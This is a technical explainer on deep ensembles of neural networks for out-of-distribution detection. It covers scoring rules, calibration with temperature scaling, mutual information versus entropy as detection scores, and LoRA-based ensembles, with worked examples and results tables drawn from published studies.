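If member m gives class k the probability pₘₖ, the ensemble's probability for that class is

p̄ₖ = (p₁ₖ + p₂ₖ + … + p_Mₖ) / M

The ensemble has to average its members' probabilities, not their logits. If one member outputs (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.5, 0.5), averaging the probabilities gives the first class 0.745. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives it 0.909, because the confident member dominates. It is also easy to leave a fixed random seed in the training script by mistake. All M runs may then produce the same network, in which case the members will always make identical predictions.

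Most people tune settings such as weight decay on a single network and reuse them for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared this with tuning for the whole ensemble's performance on image, graph, table and text data. Joint tuning generally matched or beat individual tuning, most clearly in deciding when to stop training. A little overfitting by each member does less harm to the ensemble, because averaging removes some of the resulting error. But joint tuning needs validation data that no member has trained on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest a compromise in which the members' held-out sets overlap only partly.

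### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule grades a predicted set of probabilities once the true label is known. Let q be the true class probabilities for an input, p the network's prediction, and S(p, q) the average score that p earns when labels come from q, with higher scores being better. The rule is proper if

S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only when p = q

A network therefore earns its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. (Statisticians often call a rule with this equality condition "strictly proper".)

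The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Cross-entropy is its negative, so minimising cross-entropy maximises the score. The score is proper because S(p, q) − S(q, q) is never positive, which follows from log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u.

Σ qₖ log pₖ − Σ qₖ log qₖ = Σ qₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) ≤ Σ qₖ(pₖ/qₖ − 1) = Σ pₖ − Σ qₖ = 0

Equality in log u ≤ u − 1 holds only at u = 1, so the two scores are equal only when every pₖ equals qₖ. This result is called Gibbs' inequality.

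For example, suppose that 70% of pictures with a certain blurred shape show cats and 30% show dogs. Reporting a probability of 0.7 for cat gives an average logarithmic score of −0.611. Reporting 0.9 gives −0.765 and reporting 0.5 gives −0.693, so both exaggeration and excessive caution lower the score. A rule that used the probability given to the true label as the score would not be proper. If p is the probability reported for cat, the average score would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the rule would favour claiming certainty.

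The Brier score, which uses the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label written as ones and zeros, is also proper.

Nearly all classifiers already train with cross-entropy, so this step usually changes nothing. The inequality concerns the expected score over the true distribution, but a large network sees a finite training set and can lower its loss by giving every training label a probability near 1. The inequality also doesn't constrain the network's output for inputs that never occur in training, so any help the ensemble gives with those has to come from the other steps.

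### Why every member gets the whole training set

Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on its own random resample of the data. Each resample is made by drawing N items from a set of N, putting each one back before the next draw. The chance that a given item appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as N grows. On CIFAR-10, each member would train on only about 31,600 different images out of 50,000.

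Bagging is a good way to get variety when training always ends at the same solution for the same data. But neural networks have many solutions and already reach different ones from different starting weights, so with bagging each member loses over a third of its distinct examples for variety the ensemble would have had anyway. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and they cite a separate group that had found the same when measuring accuracy. Fredsgaard and Schmidt add that the starting weights are the main source of variety, while the order of the training data contributes less.

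### Optional adversarial training

In the optional fourth step, the training code changes each image's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on both the original and the changed image with the same label.

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ loss)

Training uses the adversarial attack that inspired ODIN's perturbation, to make the predictions change smoothly around each training image. The recommended perturbation size ε is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255.

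Leaving out adversarial training is a reasonable default, because its benefit was uneven. On MNIST, it improved accuracy and the probability scores at every ensemble size, and it did better than adding random steps of the same size to the inputs. On SVHN, it helped slightly with a single network, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the ensemble without it to save computation.

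### Regression in brief

For regression, where the answer is a number, each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, (log σₘ²)/2 + (y − μₘ)²/(2σₘ²) plus a constant. The ensemble's mean μ* is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

The ensemble's total variance equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, identify the first part with aleatoric uncertainty and the second with epistemic uncertainty. Using only the second part can make prediction intervals too narrow. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used only the spread of five networks' predictions to estimate the release years of songs,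 their 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

### Four scores from one ensemble

An ensemble of M classifiers gives M sets of class probabilities for each input, which can be reduced to one detection score in several ways. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.693.

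| Score | Formula | Value that suggests an OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum averaged probability | Largest p̄ₖ | Low |
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | High |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) | High |
| Average of a per-member score | (1/M) Σ sₘ(x) | Low |

The maximum averaged probability is the softmax score of the ensemble. With two classes it ranks inputs as predictive entropy does, but with more classes the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

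Mutual information measures the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the members, after subtracting the uncertainty in their individual predictions. The name comes from a thought experiment in which someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its probabilities. The mutual information is how much one could learn from the label alone about which member was picked. It is zero if all the members give the same probabilities, and it cannot exceed log M, which is 1.609 for five members.

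The last score applies a single-network detector to each member and averages the results. The per-member score sₘ could be the softmax score, the top logit or the ODIN score.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define the disagreement of an ensemble differently, as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between each member and the average. A KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Writing out the sum gives

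Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log pₘₖ − Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ

The first term on the right is −Σₘ H(pₘ). In the second, adding up pₘₖ over the members gives M p̄ₖ, so the double sum is M Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, or −M H(p̄). Subtracting it gives

Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = M H(p̄) − Σₘ H(pₘ) = M × mutual information

For a fixed ensemble, disagreement and mutual information therefore rank inputs identically. But a threshold on the sum doesn't carry over to an ensemble of a different size, because the sum is M times the average divergence.

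### Three cases with two members

The differences between these scores are easiest to see with two members and two classes, cat and dog.

| Outputs of the two members | Maximum averaged probability | Average softmax score | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
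| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row shows what a blurred picture of a cat or dog should produce. Each member predicts (0.5, 0.5), so the averaged probabilities are also (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so the difference is zero.

In the second row, the members confidently predict different classes, as they might for a tapir. The average is again (0.5, 0.5), so the maximum averaged probability and predictive entropy are the same as for the blurred cat. But each member's entropy is only 0.056, which leaves a mutual information of 0.637 and a disagreement of twice that, 1.274. In principle, a detector using mutual information can flag the tapir and accept the blurred cat, although mutual information doesn't always make a better detector in practice. The average softmax score is 0.99 because it averages each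 member's maximum probability, regardless of which class that member chose.

The third row could come from a clear photograph of a cat or from an unfamiliar animal that produces the same outputs. All four scores accept it in either case, which is an error if the animal is unfamiliar, and no other way of combining the outputs could distinguish the two. Adding members helps only if some of them disagree. For example, when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

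### The original tests

That example comes from one of their three tests on unfamiliar classes. In the first, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letter images of the same size. In the second, they trained convolutional networks on SVHN street numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10 objects. In the third, they trained on the dogs in ImageNet and tested on the other classes.

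Predictive entropy stayed low on familiar digits. On letters, it rose as the ensemble grew, much faster than it did with MC-dropout, which relies on a single network and still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The street-number test gave a similar result, and on ImageNet the ensemble's uncertainty about the non-dog classes also improved with more members.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged all this from histograms of entropy and confidence, and reported no FPR95, AUROC or other detection rate. A histogram can show that the scores for unfamiliar inputs have moved in the right direction, but many of them may still overlap with the scores for familiar inputs. The first two tests are also easy by later standards, because letters look plainly different from digits, as do street numbers from animals.

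One experiment came closer to a detection test by mixing digits and letters and measuring accuracy only on inputs above a confidence threshold, with every letter counted as an error. The ensembles made far fewer confident mistakes than MC-dropout, but accuracy in this test depends on the proportion of letters, so it can't be converted into a detection rate without more information.

The results on ordinary ImageNet images are more precise. The table gives the top-1 error, which is the share of images for which the model's most probable class is wrong, and the negative log-likelihood, which is the average cross-entropy on the test images.

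| Members | Top-1 error | Negative log-likelihood | Share of the ten-member gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 54% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 72% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 88% |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 100% |

Five members give about 88% of the ten-member gain, which supports the default of M = 5. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, explain why the gains shrink in this way. For one input, let μ be the average probability that members give the correct class and σ² its variance across members. For a large ensemble of n members, the expected negative log-likelihood is approximately

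−log μ + σ²/(2μ²n)

The second term is the penalty for having only n members. If it were exactly proportional to 1/n for all n, going from one member to five would remove 80% of it, and going to ten would remove 90%. Five members would therefore give 80/90, or 89%, of the ten-member gain. By the same calculation, two members would give 56% and three would give 74%. The ImageNet figures are within two percentage points of all three predictions, even though the proof only covers large n. In their own CIFAR experiments, Lobacheva and colleagues found that the penalty fell slightly more slowly than 1/n.

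These figures describe how well the ensemble handles familiar images. They don't show how many members are enough for detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether ensembles stay calibrated when the inputs change. They trained ten-member ensembles of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet. They then made 80 corrupted versions of each test set by applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each.

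Corruption is a non-semantic shift, so every image still has a correct label and we can measure calibration. We can't do this for images of unknown classes, because none of the model's possible answers is right. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Each cell shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
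|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 |
| MC-dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |

The ensemble's advantage is in the harder cases. At the upper quartile, its gap is 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on ImageNet, compared with 18.0 and 12.9 for temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the overconfidence on those images, but overconfidence grows as the images get worse. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and MC-dropout both have a smaller gap than the ensemble at the lower quartile, and MC-dropout also has a slightly smaller median gap.

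The ensembles were also the most accurate on corrupted images. To check whether this was only because ten networks have more weights than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the MC-dropout network for CIFAR-10. Neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a network with twice the filters is still much smaller than ten networks. Ensembles of up to 50 members did even better, but five members gave most of the benefit.

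The ranking changed on some other data. A method that learns a probability distribution over a network's weights did best on shifted MNIST digits. When Ovadia and colleagues randomised the inputs to a model that predicts ad clicks, the ensemble's median calibration gap was 10.0 points, slightly worse than the single network's 9.7.

They also tested fully unfamiliar inputs, again without reporting FPR95 or AUROC. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 had high entropy on SVHN, but temperature scaling gave the highest. A temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of familiar images, so this result doesn't make temperature scaling the better detector. In another test, they trained models on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 unknown classes at test time. The ensemble did best, but its predictions with at least 90% confidence were still right less than 65% of the time.

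### Temperature before or after averaging

An ensemble can also use temperature scaling, but calibrating each member separately and then averaging makes the result underconfident. A member's top probability is always at least as high as the probability it gives to the ensemble's chosen class. The ensemble's confidence therefore can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they choose different classes. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence matches their average accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so its confidence is too low. Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if the members and the ensemble all have an average confidence equal to their accuracy, the ensemble can be no more accurate than its average member.

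Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect with ResNets trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8 points | 1.17 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9 points | 0.782 |
| Single network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1 points | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of separately calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 points | 0.859 |
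| Ensemble with one temperature after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4 points | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members before averaging raises the ensemble's calibration gap from 5.9 to 13.2 points. The plain ensemble does fairly well because its members' overconfidence partly cancels the loss of confidence from averaging. Members that are already underconfident have no overconfidence to offset that loss. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The gap was 7.0 points for one network and 13.9 for an ensemble of 30. Applying a single temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's gap to 3.3.

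The temperature should therefore come from the whole ensemble's performance on validation images. There are two ways to apply it. One shared temperature can divide the logits of every member before averaging. Alternatively, the averaged probabilities can go through the formula

p̄ₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ^(1/T)

Scaling after averaging never changes the predicted class, while scaling before averaging occasionally does. Otherwise the two perform similarly, as Rahaman and Thiery found and Fredsgaard and Schmidt confirmed. Lobacheva and colleagues also found similar results, with a slight advantage in most cases for scaling before averaging. Wu and Gales compared scaling after averaging with giving each member its own temperature before averaging. Scaling afterwards left a smaller calibration gap for all four architectures they tested on CIFAR-100, but the difference was clear only for LeNet, an old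 and much less accurate network.

Some ensembles hardly need temperature scaling. For an ensemble of 121-layer DenseNets, Wu and Gales measured a calibration gap of 1.58 points without it and 1.56 points when it was applied after averaging. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that adding temperature scaling to an ensemble gave inconsistent results. Measuring the gap on validation images before adding temperature scaling shows whether it needs correcting.

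For mutual information, the shared temperature has to be applied to each member's output before averaging, so that the average and the members' entropies use the same probabilities. If two members both output (0.8, 0.2), each has an entropy of 0.500. Applying a temperature of 0.5 only to their average changes it to (0.941, 0.059), with an entropy of 0.224. Subtracting the members' unscaled entropy then gives −0.277, although the mutual information is zero because the members agree.

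There is little direct evidence that calibrating an ensemble helps it detect unfamiliar inputs. Rahaman and Thiery compared CIFAR-10 images with images from visually different CIFAR-100 classes. The median entropy of the unfamiliar images was higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images by 0.359 with the plain ensemble and by 0.521 with a temperature applied after averaging. They present this as a significant improvement in detection, but changing the temperature rescales the entropies of both groups, so the distance between the medians can grow even if the groups overlap as much as before. AUROC and FPR95 would have avoided this problem because they depend only on how the scores rank the inputs.

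## What disagreement between ensemble members adds

The usual argument for using mutual information as a detection score is that nothing forces an ensemble's members to agree on inputs far from the training data, so disagreement should indicate an unfamiliar input.

The argument assumes that networks with different random initialisations learn functions that differ away from the training data. If they all generalised in the same way, they would agree about a tapir as readily as about a cat. Averaging them could still improve detection, since they might make different small errors.

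### Random starts and the functions they lead to

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained from different random starts with variants of a single trained network. They made the variants by saving the network at different points in training, or by changing its final weights with random steps, dropout or draws from a normal distribution.

The weights from two random starts were almost at right angles to each other. Networks with very different weights can still compute the same function, so Fort and colleagues also measured the share of test images on which two networks predicted different classes. They divided this share by the error rate, because less accurate networks disagree more often just by making mistakes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks from different random starts disagreed more often at a given accuracy than the variants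 did. The gap was wider for harder data and stronger networks.

Training ensemble members from different random weights doesn't make their mistakes independent. If two networks each classified 90% of images correctly into ten classes and made independent mistakes, they would predict different classes for 18.9% of images. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagree less often than this.

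They also showed SVHN street numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the divergence between the predictions of five networks.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random steps from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank normal distribution around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal normal distribution around one solution | 0.034 |

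Random starts produce more than twice as much disagreement as any alternative, which supports the assumption. But detection requires more disagreement on street-number images than on CIFAR-10 images, and these figures cover only the street-number images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* argues that networks trained with the same loss function have features too similar to help a detector much, because paths of low loss usually connect them. Fort and colleagues had built such a path between two networks and found that the predictions changed along it even though the loss stayed low. A connecting path therefore doesn't make two networks alike, but this doesn't settle the objection, because they compared predictions rather than features.

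### The Bayesian reading and what disputes it

A Bayesian classifier gives every possible set of weights θ a probability based on the training data D, and averages the sets' predictions according to those probabilities.

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The posterior p(θ | D) of a neural network has many peaks, and on the Bayesian reading each ensemble member is a sample from a different peak. The average of the members' predictions then approximates the integral over the posterior, and the ensemble's mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Wilson and Izmailov with formalising this view in 2020, but notes that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

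*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows what can go wrong with a linear model that has more weights than training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs, and leaves the rest of the random start untouched. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the members' predictions for an input x is

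α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. For example, if the only training input is (1, 0), the members agree completely on (3, 0) but have a variance of 4α² on (3, 2). An exact Bayesian calculation whose prior has standard deviation τ gives τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be any size, because α is only a training setting.

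This is a serious objection to reading the variance as an amount of missing knowledge. It matters less for detection, because the factor is the same for every input and leaves the ranking unchanged. Detection has a larger problem in this example. If the training inputs cover every direction, Px is zero for all inputs, so the members always agree. Li and colleagues make a similar point about Bayesian models in general, whose epistemic uncertainty becomes small with enough training data even though OOD inputs still exist.

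In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), replacing each ensemble member with a Bayesian network raised the AUROC for OOD detection. In ensembles of 10 or 20 members, it also made predictions on in-distribution data worse.

### Ensembles against larger single networks

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether an ensemble offers anything that a better single network doesn't. They trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three architectures on ImageNet, and compared the ensembles with a large collection of existing single networks. Their shifted test sets contained newly collected images, images from another source and artificially corrupted images, all from the training classes.

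They split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts, using a quadratic measure in place of entropy.

U(p) = 1 − Σ pₖ²

U(p̄) = average of the members' U(pₘ) + variance of the members' probabilities

If one member predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), each has an uncertainty of 0.0198 and their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5. The variance, which measures disagreement, makes up the remaining 0.4802.

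The variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the usual argument implies, but so was the members' average uncertainty. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same for both. The differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

Let u be the average uncertainty of the ensemble members and v their disagreement. The best detector based on u and v ranks inputs by how much more likely that pair of values is among OOD inputs than among familiar ones.

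p_OOD(u, v) / p_in(u, v) = [p_OOD(u) / p_in(u)] × [p_OOD(v | u) / p_in(v | u)]

If v has the same distribution for both kinds of input once u is known, the last factor is 1 and the disagreement adds no information. The detector could then use average uncertainty alone.

Abe and colleagues also checked that exact Bayesian inference does give unfamiliar inputs a higher variance at the same level of noise. They therefore advise against treating ensemble members as true samples from the posterior, though they don't entirely reject the Bayesian interpretation.

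To see what disagreement measures, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected images of the same classes. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images, about as high as between two ensembles with matching performance. The variance among the members' predictions equals the average amount by which combining them improves the Brier score, so disagreement tends to be higher on images where a larger network would also do better.

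The ensembles also had the accuracy on shifted images expected of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images. The same held for log-likelihood, the Brier score and a measure of calibration. Combining different architectures didn't change this.

Abe and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is a convenient way to get a better classifier, but isn't fundamentally different from a better single network. They concede that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Their shifted images all belong to the training classes, so these experiments don't show how useful disagreement is for detecting images from new classes.

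### Disagreement as a score for new classes

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) directly tested the detection of new classes. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine other image collections as OOD data. The table gives FPR95 for four of the collections and the average over all nine.

| OOD images | Single network: entropy | Ensemble: predictive entropy | Ensemble: average entropy | Ensemble: mutual information | Ensemble: average energy |
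|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 82.3% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| Caltech-45 | 64.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 70.8% | 67.8% | 66.5% | 78.4% | 57.4% |
| iNaturalist | 59.2% | 57.2% | 52.3% | 90.1% | 40.1% |
| Average over nine collections | 62.1% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 78.8% | 43.4% |

Average entropy is the mean of the members' entropies, so it doesn't measure disagreement between them. Predictive entropy includes disagreement but does only about as well as average entropy. Mutual information, which measures only disagreement, does worse than a single network on all four collections, and is 31 points worse on iNaturalist.

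Mutual information is high only when the individual members are confident, but good classifiers are often unsure about unfamiliar images. The invented example below has two classes and two members.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| First member | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Second member | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| Average entropy | 0.333 | 0.673 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.431 | 0.693 |
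| Mutual information | 0.098 | 0.020 |

The two members choose different classes for the unfamiliar image, but both are so unsure that its mutual information is low. The familiar image has almost five times as much mutual information because one member is much more confident than the other. Mutual information therefore wrongly ranks the familiar image as the more unfamiliar, although both entropy scores rank the images correctly.

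ImageNet-O, the exception among the nine collections, fits this explanation. Its images were selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently, and mutual information was the best score there. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images make the individual members more confident, which leaves more room for them to disagree.

A simpler explanation for the ensemble's overall advantage is that each member's entropy is an imperfect detector, and different members make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. In this explanation, the differences between members help by making the average more accurate, rather than by signalling that an input is out-of-distribution.

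If that is right, averaging should also help better scores. Xia and Bouganis tested this with energy, which is −log Σ exp(zₖ), where zₖ are the logits. Unlike the softmax score, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. The average FPR95 was 47.7% using energy from a single network and 43.4% using the mean energy of five. Switching from entropy to energy helped a single network more than adding four members did.

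### Where disagreement does better

In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), disagreement between ensemble members detected out-of-distribution hospital records better than the softmax score did. Five networks trained on records of intensive-care patients had to detect records of newborns. Mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for the softmax score. The result comes from a single ensemble, so some of the difference may be luck.

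*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) also reports favourable results for ensembles in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Ensembles detected OOD images better than the other methods tested, and their disagreement was less prone to shrink towards zero. But the tests didn't vary network size, so they don't address Abe and colleagues' argument that a larger single network could do as well.

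So the evidence against mutual information is strongest for image classification, and even there it has exceptions. Mutual information is still worth testing on data that are very different from photographs.

### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose two of four members predict (0.99, 0.01) for cat and dog, and the other two predict (0.01, 0.99). Their mutual information is 0.637. If we pair each cat prediction with a dog prediction and average within the pairs, both pairs give (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information between the pairs is then zero, even though the members within each pair still disagree.

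total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As groups of networks get larger, their average predictions converge and the disagreement between the groups tends to zero. Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups disagreed less, and the AUROC of mutual information on SVHN slowly fell.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself work like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In tests on MNIST, wider networks disagreed less on both familiar digits and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for images of clothing still rose slightly. AUROC depends only on which kind of image scores higher, so it can rise even when disagreement shrinks for both. However, Kirsch reports that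 an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection on CIFAR-10 got much worse as networks grew.

To look for ensemble members hidden in a wide network, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from it by switching off different sets of weights. Together they recovered most of the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble. But their predictive entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's, so more disagreement didn't mean better detection. Kirsch calls the results consistent with his hypothesis but not proof of it.

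Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, traced part of the cause to the small number of members in an ensemble. Suppose four of five members are certain that an image shows a cat, and the fifth gives dog a probability of 0.1. The average entropy is 0.065, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 0.033. This is the highest mutual information that five two-class predictions can have at the same predictive entropy. When all the members are nearly certain, the mutual information therefore has to be smaller than the average entropy. With ten members, the maximum mutual information at this predictive entropy rises to 0.048.

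Larger networks tend to be more confident, which brings more of their predictions into this range. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding out three classes as OOD data. As the networks grew, mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy, but detection improved. The members' average entropy often detected OOD inputs better than mutual information did, although mutual information is supposed to be the part that signals unfamiliar inputs. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share of mutual information and improved detection with both scores.

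Low disagreement therefore doesn't make an ensemble of large networks a bad detector. But a mutual information threshold that works for small networks may accept almost every input with larger ones, so the threshold needs resetting whenever the network size changes.

### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

Few people can afford to train five large language models from scratch. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) proposes building all the members on one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains small additions to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Many members can therefore share one copy of the base model, although each still needs its own forward pass.

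The usual argument applies less well to such an ensemble, because the members share everything the base model learned and only the small additions start from different random values. If the base model represents an unfamiliar text misleadingly, all the members receive the same misleading features.

Even so, LoRA ensembles can improve detection. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to classify the sentiment of short extracts from film reviews. It used newsgroup posts as far-OOD data and longer film reviews as near-OOD data. The table gives AUROC for predictive entropy.

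| Method | Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA model | 84.1% | 62.3% |
| Ensemble of five LoRA models | 92.1% | 73.8% |
| One LoRA model with a Bayesian treatment of its weights | 93.4% | 76.1% |

The ensemble clearly beats the single LoRA model, but predictive entropy combines disagreement between members with their average entropy, so the gain could come from either. The Bayesian model does slightly better than the ensemble, so the improvement doesn't require separate members.

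*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) looked at the two parts separately in another Bayesian version of LoRA. Both parts differed between familiar and unfamiliar texts, but the part that measures average uncertainty differed more. This resembles the ImageNet result, though the model wasn't a deep ensemble.

In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), mutual information alone separated news articles from sentiment data with an AUROC of 79% to 81%, so it can be a usable score for a fine-tuned language model. The comparison doesn't show whether plain confidence would have done better, because it left out the ordinary fine-tuned model, which has no mutual information.

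The benefit of an ensemble can also disappear when the data change. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested five LoRA models that answered questions about chest X-rays and differed only in random seed. On images from another hospital, the ensemble was no better than a single model at ranking answers by reliability. This test measured how well the models' errors could be caught, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

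Ensemble members that share a base model can detect OOD inputs better than members trained separately. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) used 16 members on one image model trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as OOD data. It detected OOD images better than an ensemble of 16 separate networks. But a single LoRA model also beat the separate networks, so much of the advantage came from how the model was trained rather than from having several members.

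### Cheaper ensembles

An ordinary ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and computation of one. More efficient versions reduce one or more of these requirements, usually by making the members less independent.

- **MC-dropout** runs one network several times, so it saves training and storage but not computation at test time. Its samples stay close to a single solution.
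- **BatchEnsemble** gives the members a common set of weights, which each member rescales with its own small set of numbers.
- **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to handle several images at once with a separate output head for each. At test time, every head receives the same image, so one pass gives several predictions.

Abe and colleagues tested the robustness of all three and found that, like full ensembles, they did no better on shifted images than their performance on familiar images would predict. We can't infer from this how much detection performance they lose on new classes.

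Removing parts of a network can also reduce the computing resources each member needs. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) pruned the attention heads of transformers, the units that relate different parts of the input to each other. In its tests with BERT, a language model, one of the pruned ensembles had the best average AUROC, 77.6%, when the softmax score was the detector. It also had the lowest average FPR95, though this was still 55.1%. Pruning can therefore preserve the benefit of averaging, but this result is only weak evidence about disagreement, because the softmax score doesn't measure it separately.

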